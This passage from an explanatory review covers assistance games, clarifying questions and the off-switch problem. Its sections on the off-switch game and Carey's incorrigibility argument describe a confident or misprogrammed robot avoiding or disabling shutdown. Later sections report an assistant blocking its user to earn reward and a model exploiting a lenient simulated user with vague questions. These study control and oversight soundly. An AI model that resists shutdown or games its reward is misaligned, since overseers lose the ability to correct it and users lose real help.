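This flaw does little harm in Newman's cupboard, where the assistant can't ask questions and the person corrects every mistake. The only effect is that the assistant never chooses where to put a mug in order to learn about the plates.

### What a question is worth

The value of information is the difference between how well the assistant expects to do with an answer and how well it expects to do without one:

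value = E over answers [max over actions E(reward | action, answer)] − max over actions E(reward | action)

In the illustration, a truthful answer raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 1, so it is worth 0.3, three times the penalty for asking. Now suppose the person can also correct a mistake, with a penalty of 0.2.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Act, with no chance of correction | 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 |
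| Ask, then act | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Act, and let the person correct a mistake | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) | 0.94 |

The assistant should ask first if its action is final, but act without asking if the person can correct the action afterwards. Asking always carries a penalty of 0.1, while a correction carries a penalty of 0.2 and is needed only in the 30% of cases where the assistant is wrong, so the average penalty for acting is 0.06.

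If corrections are hard enough that each one lowers the payoff by more than about 0.33, asking is better again. The same assistant might therefore reasonably ask someone who has trouble lifting things and not ask their housemate. The value of acting also depends on whether the person notices the mistake. If they notice it with probability r, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.24r, so r must be above 83% for acting to be better than asking.

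Unreliable answers reduce the value of a question. If the person's answer is right 90% of the time, asking has a net value of 0.8. If it is right only 70% of the time, an answer favoring the less likely intent makes the two intents equally likely. Neither answer then gives the assistant a reason to change its action, so the question is worth nothing.

A question can also remove a lot of uncertainty without being useful. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure which of two shelves a mug belongs on, and thinks it equally likely that the handle should point left or right. Asking about the handle removes 1 bit of uncertainty and asking about the shelf removes only 0.88, so an assistant that tries to learn as much as possible asks about the handle, even if the person hardly cares which way it points.

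### How REVOIR chooses

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this comparison to assistants built on language models. Their method, REVOIR, treats a conversation as an assistance game in which θ is a description, in ordinary language, of what the user means. At each turn:

1. A language model proposes several possible intents and scores how well each one fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as its belief.
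2. The model drafts some questions. For each question, it simulates the answer that a user with each possible intent would give.
3. REVOIR updates its belief after each simulated answer, drafts the action it would then take, and rates that action against the possible intents. The average rating, minus the cost of the exchange, is the value of asking.
4. REVOIR also drafts and rates an action it could take immediately. If the user can make corrections, it simulates those too, and adds the value of acting again after a correction.
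5. It asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

In the question-answering test, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its strongest belief. An assistant that is 70% sure expects a correction 30% of the time, as in the table above. The user sets a word budget, which determines the penalty for talking. Messages within the budget have no penalty, and the penalty then rises to 1 for a message twice the budget's length.

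REVOIR considers only one question at a time, so it can guess when asking several questions would be better. Suppose a mug is equally likely to belong on either of two shelves in either of two cupboards. Putting it in the right place earns a reward of 1, and asking about either the cupboard or the shelf reduces the reward by 0.3. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.25, while asking one question first gives 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so REVOIR would guess. Asking both questions would give 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A planner that searches several moves ahead, like AssistanceZero's, could find that plan.

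### Fewer questions, mostly with simulated users

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. A language model played the user, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. "Exchanges" counts the assistant's questions plus the user's corrections.

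| Method | Questions if the answer is final | Score | Exchanges if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct: the model reasons and decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Reduce uncertainty, at the largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
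| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |

REVOIR's main advantage here is needing fewer exchanges. At all but the smallest budget, it also used fewer exchanges in total when the user could correct it, while the other interactive methods used more. The differences in score are small, and ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR when corrections were possible. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct when the answer was final.

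The second test, ADAPT, is closer to household help. The assistant cooks in a text simulation with more than 230 objects, for a user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With a few examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users from the example set and 56% of those of new users. A policy fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked by about six percentage points. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions.

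REVOIR asked all its questions before it started cooking, which put it at a disadvantage because the other methods could ask while cooking. But the test set almost no penalty for asking, so it is stronger evidence that REVOIR asks useful questions than that it weighs the penalty properly. Even the best result left more than 40% of the preferences unsatisfied.

More reasoning did not make models better at asking questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini in ReAct above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. They conclude that the model used the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer, without checking whether it had understood the request. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

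All the users in these experiments were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people from their university judge recorded conversations from the question-answering test. These judges agreed with the simulated user in 64 of the 71 conversations where it accepted the answer, but in only 8 of the 18 where it rejected the answer. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulation suggests. In another test, the simulated user replied to one in five questions or answers with something like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, although it didn't account for such replies.

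### Asking the right thing and stopping in time

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to ask useful questions instead of calculating their value each time. They remove some details from a detailed description of a photograph and have the assistant question a simulated user who knows the full description. The reward is the share of missing details that the assistant recovers. When it could ask one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78%, compared with 28% before training. Without questions, it recovered 14%, slightly less than before training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

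They then tested the assistant with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs with an image generator. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, though the exchanges were longer, at 267 words instead of 195. Clarification increased the images' similarity to the photographs by 0.016 on a scale with a maximum of 1, about twice the improvement with the untrained model. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but the participants could look at the target the whole time, and someone furnishing a new kitchen may not have a target yet.

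In that study, people decided when to end the questions. When the trained models decided this in simulation, they tended to stop too soon, and the share of missing details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures both what a model asks and when it stops. Its benchmark gives a model 1 point for identifying the user's intent and subtracts penalties for the words it uses and for useless questions. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each identified the intent about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 scored 0.66 and Scout 0.44, because Scout took more turns and asked more useless questions. K2-Think V2 identified the intent 74% of the time but scored −4.2.

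Ta and colleagues also score each model against a reference planner, where 0 means as good as the planner and 1 means no better than answering immediately. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.56, so it achieved less than half of the planner's improvement over answering immediately. These scores depend on the benchmark's simplified list of intents and useful questions. Models also did worse when the simulated user was vague or self-contradictory. On a separate scale where higher is better, Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.57 with a cooperative user to 0.40 with a contradictory one, and it took more than twice as many turns.

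The assistant can also answer several interpretations at once. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to choose between guessing, listing several answers and asking, given a stated penalty for each question and each word. Suppose either a question or 40 more words would raise expected accuracy by 20 points. Asking is worthwhile if the penalty for a question is below 20 points, and listing is worthwhile if the penalty per word is below 0.5 points. A list might suit someone at a desk but not someone listening to a robot while cooking. The trained assistant adjusted properly to the stated penalties, including ones it had not seen in training. Models that were only given instructions did not, even when they reasoned step by step.

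A test can give misleading results if it doesn't penalize long answers. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing actors from four versions. Because the scoring did not penalize length, the model scored higher by answering this way, without asking any questions, than it did with any interactive method.

### Letting the person veto an action

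Instead of asking what the person wants, an assistant can announce what it is about to do and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot has a reason to allow this. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot doesn't, but it has a belief about it. It has three options:

- act without giving the person a chance to intervene, for a result of U;
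- switch itself off, for a result of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person never errs, they allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

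Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than either alternative, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because, as with a question, the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive before anything irreversible happens. This works only because the decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, which is less than acting.

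The person may also make mistakes. If they make the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.4, this equals 2, and waiting no longer has an advantage. The same calculation shows that a more confident robot quickly loses its reason to wait.

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Wait for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
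|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should wait as long as the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance of human error gives it a reason to disable its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

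They also model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) object that this makes the person an irrational player and that the original calculation relies on unrealistic assumptions, including that the robot's belief about U is normally distributed. They develop a fully game-theoretic version. Their objections don't affect the theorem about a rational person, which holds for any belief the robot has about U.

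### When the robot has the wrong reward function

Carey (2017) makes a more serious criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The robot defers because it thinks its action might be bad, but a programming error can make it rule out that possibility.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has written 2 + 52θ by mistake. This robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever it believes about θ, and nothing the person tells it about θ can change its choice. As a result, the person loses 50 in 5% of all games, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The game therefore has a negative expected value for the person even if everything else goes as well as possible.

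An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot continues because it values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that starts the risky one. The expected value of this strategy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid situations in which anyone could switch it off. A faulty robot has a reason to do that, because it expects to lose reward if someone stops it. Carey considers two repairs:

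- Give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Robots without the fault then shut down too, and the person gets nothing.
- Pay the robot whatever it would have earned by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, but fails if it gains a little, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small, verified piece of code, and not on a correct prior and reward function.

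This argument doesn't disprove the off-switch theorem, because Carey's faulty robot violates the theorem's assumptions. But designers need an off switch most when their assumptions are wrong. *Human Control* (2023) clarifies what they have to ensure. It proves that a CIRL system shuts down appropriately if certain conditions hold, including that the system can control its own shutdown, knows what the person has observed, and works with a person who doesn't request shutdown unnecessarily.

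Another response is to question whether a robot should accept every shutdown request. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the desired behavior relative to particular circumstances. It also drops an earlier requirement that a robot never cause a shutdown request, because a robot whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage such a request.

The two approaches can also work together. A hard-coded switch stops a robot with a faulty reward function if the robot reaches it, and appropriate uncertainty gives a robot without that fault a reason not to avoid the switch. Neither stops a faulty robot that can get around the switch, so the designer also has to make the switch physically difficult to avoid.

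### How obedient an assistant should be

A veto can only stop the assistant, but an order can require it to do something harmful. In an example from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for refusals, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot could refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. The benchmark includes a policy that obeys every order, to measure the harm this causes.

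*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers what they want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. Carey points out that this result, too, requires the robot to have the correct belief.

A mug can illustrate both claims. Suppose 97% of people want a certain mug on the bottom shelf, but this person says "top", and people misspeak 10% of the time. The probability that the mug belongs on top is

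(0.03 × 0.9) / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1) = 22%.

A robot that ignores the order is right 78% of the time. But suppose the designer overestimated how many people want the mug on the bottom shelf, and only half do. The robot makes the same calculation and still ignores the order, but now it is wrong 90% of the time. If the person repeats the order and the robot treats this as independent evidence, it becomes 71% confident that the person wants the top shelf and obeys, though it should have obeyed the first time.

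Milli and colleagues study how robots can detect that their model is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. In one of their proposals, which Carey describes, the robot follows the person's orders for a fixed period and then checks how accurately its model predicts those orders. The assistant that sorted fragile dishes by color and size would probably fail this check, because each of its explanations fitted only half of the person's moves. Carey replies that a robot protected against some errors will still resist correction if it has other errors. For example, a trial period in an ordinary week may not reveal what the robot would do in a fire.

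### What uncertainty still protects against

The assistant's uncertainty is most useful when its prior is wrong but still includes the truth. In the earlier example, where asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1, suppose the assistant's action is final. If the two intents are equally likely but the assistant is 95% sure of one, it acts and gets 0.5 on average, when asking would have given 0.9. If the assistant thinks the intents are equally likely but one really has a probability of 95%, it asks and gets 0.9, when acting on that intent would have given 0.95 on average. The assistant therefore loses 0.4 by being too confident, compared with only 0.05 by being too uncertain.

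Corrections make overconfidence less harmful. If the person can fix a mistake at a loss of 0.2, the overconfident assistant gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, the same as if it had asked. An assistant whose prior may be wrong should therefore start with actions that are easy to undo. When its next action is final, asking a question may also let it learn more than the inference ceiling allows from one ordinary action.

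The protection is weaker when the true goal is missing from the assistant's list. The assistant with the fragile dishes became 90% sure of the wrong shelf for the last mug, so a question with a penalty of 0.1 would have seemed no better than acting. REVOIR can partly remedy this by proposing new intents as the conversation goes on. But it simulates answers only from the intents it has already proposed, so it can underestimate the value of an open question such as "Why did you move that?"

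A robot with a wrong model of the person may defer too little or too much. In the off-switch example with a 60% chance of a good action, suppose the person errs 5% of the time but the robot thinks they err 45% of the time. The robot acts and gets an average of 2, when waiting would have given 5.5. If the robot instead believes the person never errs, but they err half the time, it waits and gets an average of 1, when acting would have given 2. In this example, trusting the person too much loses less than trusting them too little. The opposite can be true when the robot is usually right. With a 95% chance of a good action and a person who errs 40% of the time, wrongly trusting the person lowers the average from 9 to 5.5.

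Uncertainty about θ does not protect against a reward function like the one in Carey's faulty robot, which assigns a high reward to a harmful action for every possible θ. Questions and corrections can only change which values of θ the robot considers likely. People need a way to stop the robot that doesn't depend on its calculations, such as a power switch it cannot reach.

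## Testing whether the assistant helps

An assistant can ask good questions and learn from every correction and still create more work than it saves. Suppose someone takes 15 seconds to load each of 40 dishes into a dishwasher, or 600 seconds in total. An assistant then loads 20 of the dishes and gets 8 wrong. The person loads the other 20 and corrects those 8, so they make 28 moves instead of 40, which is 30% fewer. But if they also spend 10 seconds checking each dish the assistant loaded, the job takes them 620 seconds, 20 more than working alone. Counting only moves would make the assistant seem helpful even though it slightly slowed the person down.

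### What to measure

Every common measure of assistance has a problem of this kind.

| Measure | A good result suggests that | It can also happen when |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | the assistant does nearly as well as one that knew the goal | even an assistant that knew the goal would be slower than the person alone |
| Task completion | the job gets done | the person does all the work, or the scoring rule differs from what they wanted |
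| The person's actions | the person has less to do | they spend the time checking and waiting, or give up |
| The assistant's share of the work | the assistant takes work off the person | it takes over jobs they wanted to do, or gets in their way |
| Idle time | nobody is waiting for the robot | the robot keeps busy making mistakes |
| Corrections | the assistant has learned the preference | the person has stopped looking, or the assistant does very little |
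| Rated helpfulness | people like working with the assistant | they misjudge how much time it saves, or want to please the researchers |

Regret is the standard measure in theory, but researchers can calculate it only if they know θ, which limits it to simulations and to studies where they assign participants a goal. The choice of comparison also affects whose mistakes add to the regret. If researchers compare the pair with the best joint policies, as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* does, regret can rise because the person gives unclear signals or because the assistant misreads clear ones.

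### The person working alone

Researchers can't use these measures to tell whether the assistant is worth having unless the same people also do the task without it. People are poor judges of whether an assistant helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They predicted that the tools would cut their time by 24%, but the tools slowed them down. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the result may not hold for programmers today, but it still shows that a study can reach the wrong conclusion if it only asks people whether they expect to save time.

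For some users, the test should also measure how well they do without the assistant. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) has people solve a problem with an AI assistant and then a similar one without it. An assistant for someone relearning kitchen skills after a stroke needs a test like this, because it could score well every day by doing everything and leave the person no better at doing it alone.

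It is also useful to compare the assistant with a human helper, since perfect assistance may be impossible. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 50 people took the assistant's place and questioned a simulated shopper for up to 15 turns, then ranked 15 products. They put the right product first in 48% of sessions, ranging from 18% for a travel mug to 67% for dog treats, compared with the roughly 7% that would be expected from random guessing. An assistant that was right in half of the sessions would look mediocre next to a perfect score but would do about as well as a person.

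### Four tests instead of one average

An average over a whole study can hide the cases that matter most for the claim that assistants need both a good starting point and fast adaptation. A researcher should report four results separately:

- **First contact.** How well does the assistant do before it has seen this person correct anything?
- **Later episodes.** How much does it improve, and how soon?
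- **Unusual preferences.** How does it do with people who differ from those in the training data?
- **A change of preference.** How long does it take to recover when the person starts wanting something else?

If 18 people each correct an assistant once a day and two others correct it nine times each, the average is only 1.8, even though those two might be better off without the assistant. Newman's simulations of BLR-HAC included later episodes and a change of preference, but no one whose preferences were far from those of the training population.

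### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

The most thorough test of an assistance game so far is *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues. Earlier experiments mostly used small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues set their game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, and only the person can see the plan.

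The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Because placing a block means choosing both a position and a type, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any given moment. The goal parameters θ are the complete plan of the house, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

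No assistant could keep a separate probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. But real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so an assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. The plans come from houses people built in an earlier project, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept the test houses separate from the training houses. Some of the work, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations requires a lot.

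### Why ordinary reinforcement learning did almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. PPO tries out actions and raises the probability of those that led to more reward than expected. An assistant trained this way easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. Without the plan, the assistant trained with the basic version of PPO contributed 0% of the house. The simulated person took 203 building actions with this assistant and 200 without it.

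The assistant must learn to predict the plan and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward is noisy because the shared score also depends on the person's actions, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. If the assistant's placements are right 40% of the time early in training, each one earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while doing nothing earns zero. The assistant therefore learns to stop building and gets no more practice at it.

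Laidlaw and colleagues tried to get the assistant to act by rewarding it only for its own actions. This change, combined with removing the network's memory and adding a bonus for placing the right type of block, raised the assistant's contribution to 7.2%. They warn in a footnote that rewarding the assistant this way could be dangerous, because it would have a reason to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

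Suppose a house needs ten more blocks and the person is about to place four of them. Under the shared reward, the pair earns 10 points whoever places the blocks. If the assistant earns points only for its own blocks, it gets 6 when the person places four, and 10 when it stands in the doorway to keep the person out and places all ten itself. Similarly, a dishwashing robot rewarded only for the plates it washes would do best by grabbing every plate before its owner could reach it. Ranking assistants by their share of the work has a similar flaw, because an assistant that keeps the person from working would rank highest.

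### Separating prediction from planning

The AssistanceZero algorithm keeps the shared reward but separates prediction from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search ahead because it is given the rules, including how a game is won. An assistant isn't given the person's next action or the correct blocks, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both and uses the predictions in its search.

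A single neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

1. how promising each of the assistant's actions looks;
2. how much reward to expect from this point on;
3. for every position in the building area, the probability of each type of block in the finished house;
4. what the person will probably do next.

The algorithm chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates taking an action, draws a likely response by the person from the fourth output, and computes the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the plans that are likely according to the third output, then repeats the process from the new state. After 100 such simulations, it favors the actions that the search visited most.

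During training, the computer has access to the plan, so it can measure how good the network's predictions are even when the assistant has placed nothing. This provides a much clearer training signal than the score. The network also learns from the search results which actions to prefer. By the end of training, it has learned enough from them to perform just as well in a test without searching.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on 1,000 games with plans they had not seen in training. A program that imitated human players played the person's role.

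| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, more of the house got built and the simulated person took 21% fewer actions. The share of the house the person built fell by more, about a quarter (from 70.8% to 52.8%), so they needed slightly more actions for each part they built. Some of those actions may have gone into undoing the assistant's mistakes.

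The network's weights don't change when the assistant is paired with a new player. Its starting point comes from the training houses, and it adapts by using the history of the current game. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a version without memory, its contribution fell from 25% to about zero. That is good evidence that adaptation matters in this game, although memory may also have made training easier. They did not test an assistant that could adapt but started with no information about houses.

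### Choosing a stand-in for the person

An assistant trained with a simulated person learns to help that simulated person, so the choice of human model matters a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build as well as possible through reinforcement learning, and one of these approximates the Boltzmann-rational person. Three imitated recordings of real players. The remaining three used piKL, a method that searches ahead for rewarding actions but stays close to what an imitation model would do.

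The recordings cover only 18 games by five people, with an expert human helper in half of them. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on games that people played alone, and lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-like (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
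| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-seeking models build far too quickly and predict people badly. Imitation alone best predicts the next action, but small errors add up over a long game and it falls behind real players. Imitation combined with planning is only slightly less accurate and builds at nearly the human pace. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the balance between imitation and planning to get this match.

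They then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with imitation and planning generally did best, and those trained with the reward-seeking models did worst. Training with a partner who never wastes a move poorly prepares an assistant to help someone who has to wander around to find the door.

The imitation models also predicted better when they could use the history of the game. This conflicts with the usual assumption that a person's behavior depends only on the current state and the goal. One likely reason is that the history reveals how skilled a player is.

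### The test with real players

For the study with people, Laidlaw and colleagues chose an assistant that had trained with the combined model. They compared it with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT assistant had first learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated games, and then to imitate an expert human helper.

Sixteen participants each built one house from the test set five times, first alone for practice and then under four conditions: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an experienced human player. The human helper couldn't see the plan either, and participants didn't know which helper they had. Because people get faster each time they build the same house, the researchers ordered the conditions with a Latin square, so that each came first, second, third and last equally often.

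| Helper | Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained assistant | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05). Many studies of assistance leave out this comparison. Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

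The study is strong evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a goal it has never seen, but weaker evidence about how such an assistant would do in a home. Each person worked with it on only one house, so the study covers their first session and learning within one task, but not later sessions. The plan was visible and fixed, so the study didn't include people who were undecided or changed their minds. All the houses came from the same collection, so nobody tested a very unusual one. The researchers counted blocks, not the time people spent walking around or monitoring the assistant.

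Some of the gap between AssistanceZero and the imitation-trained assistant may come from the amount of practice. AssistanceZero practiced for about eight million simulated steps, while the imitation-trained assistant learned how to help from nine recorded games.

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI's responses and training rewards the kind they prefer. But their study did not include a full RLHF assistant. They explain that RLHF for language models usually compares single responses, and that single actions in Minecraft are difficult to judge. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and people can't easily tell whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. That is a fair reason to leave out a full RLHF assistant, but it means the study can't show that assistance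 games work better than RLHF.

### Simulated users are too easy to help

To train a language assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using one language model to simulate the user and another to judge whether the task was completed. Many researchers already test assistants on simulated users because simulations are cheap and always available. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sensibly gave REVOIR an internal model of the user that differs from the simulator used to test it. This prevents the assistant from relying on an exact model of the simulator, but both models may still differ from real people in the same ways.

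Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured those differences in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight, and had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

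The simulated customers were polite and gave too much information at once. About 29% of the messages people wrote were short, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. A real customer might start by asking for help with a return, while a simulated one would supply a full name, an email address and an order number. People also complained when something went wrong, whereas simulators tended to just try another approach. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic, and a prompt based on these findings made one simulator less realistic overall.

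The automatic scoring also had problems, because its results often differed from what customers thought they got. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, the customer thought the agent had succeeded, and in 33% of those that passed, the customer thought it had failed or only partly succeeded. The customers were role-playing, so they might sometimes have missed a mistake that would have mattered to them later.

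Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the simulator could raise an agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. When they tested the agent with people, it succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulator's results were further from those of the second group, so a designer who relied on it would be misled more about the group the agent served worse.

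They report that the simulator made hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of the first effect may be chance. They called a task hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. Such a task would look easier in any new test, with or without people. Chance is less likely to explain the result on moderate tasks, where the success rate fell from 60% with the simulator to 39% with people.

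### Judging a simulator by the assistant it produces

A simulator can be useful for training without resembling people in every way. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore judge a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it serves real people. They trained copies of the same small language model as assistants and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was that same simulator model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

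In the user study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement. They saw answers from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. The table compares their choices with scores from simulated conversations, where AI judges rated the assistants from 0 to 100.

| Assistant's training | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator based on real messages | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
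|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| With the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| With the simulator based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The role-play-trained assistant in Suh and colleagues' study gained 20 points on its own simulator, but people couldn't tell that it was any better. Testing it on the other simulator would have partly revealed this problem, because it did much worse there than the assistant trained on real messages. Designers can run this kind of test before paying for a user study.

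Making the role-playing model larger and more capable didn't clearly help in a separate benchmark of real requests. Making the simulator trained on human messages larger did help, presumably because a larger model can learn more from the same messages. Giving the role-playing simulator personalities, such as an impatient user, helped somewhat, but not enough to close the gap.

A 58% preference rate is a modest improvement, and the study covered only writing. It also compared assistants only with each other, so it doesn't show whether people would have written something better, or faster, without one.

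### The assistant that learned to ask vague questions

An assistant can also find a weakness in a simulated user and exploit it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, wanted to train a model to ask customers useful questions on τ-bench. They rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the model's estimate of the true goal:

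reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation),

averaged over the words and word fragments in the description of the goal. In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange some sneakers. Asking whether they still want the gray pair produces no new information and earns −0.05. Asking how they want to pay produces the number of a gift card and earns 0.65.

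How well this reward works depends on how the simulated customer answers. The standard simulated customer was so cooperative that it answered questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its hidden instructions, where a real customer would probably have said no. The assistant soon asked mostly such questions and earned high rewards without learning to work out which detail was missing.

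Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter simulated customer, who answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all" and gives details only when a question asks for them. After training, the model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2. With the agent they used in training, the success rate rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8% with them. An agent that received all the customer's information at the start succeeded 18% of the time, so better questions could have helped little more.

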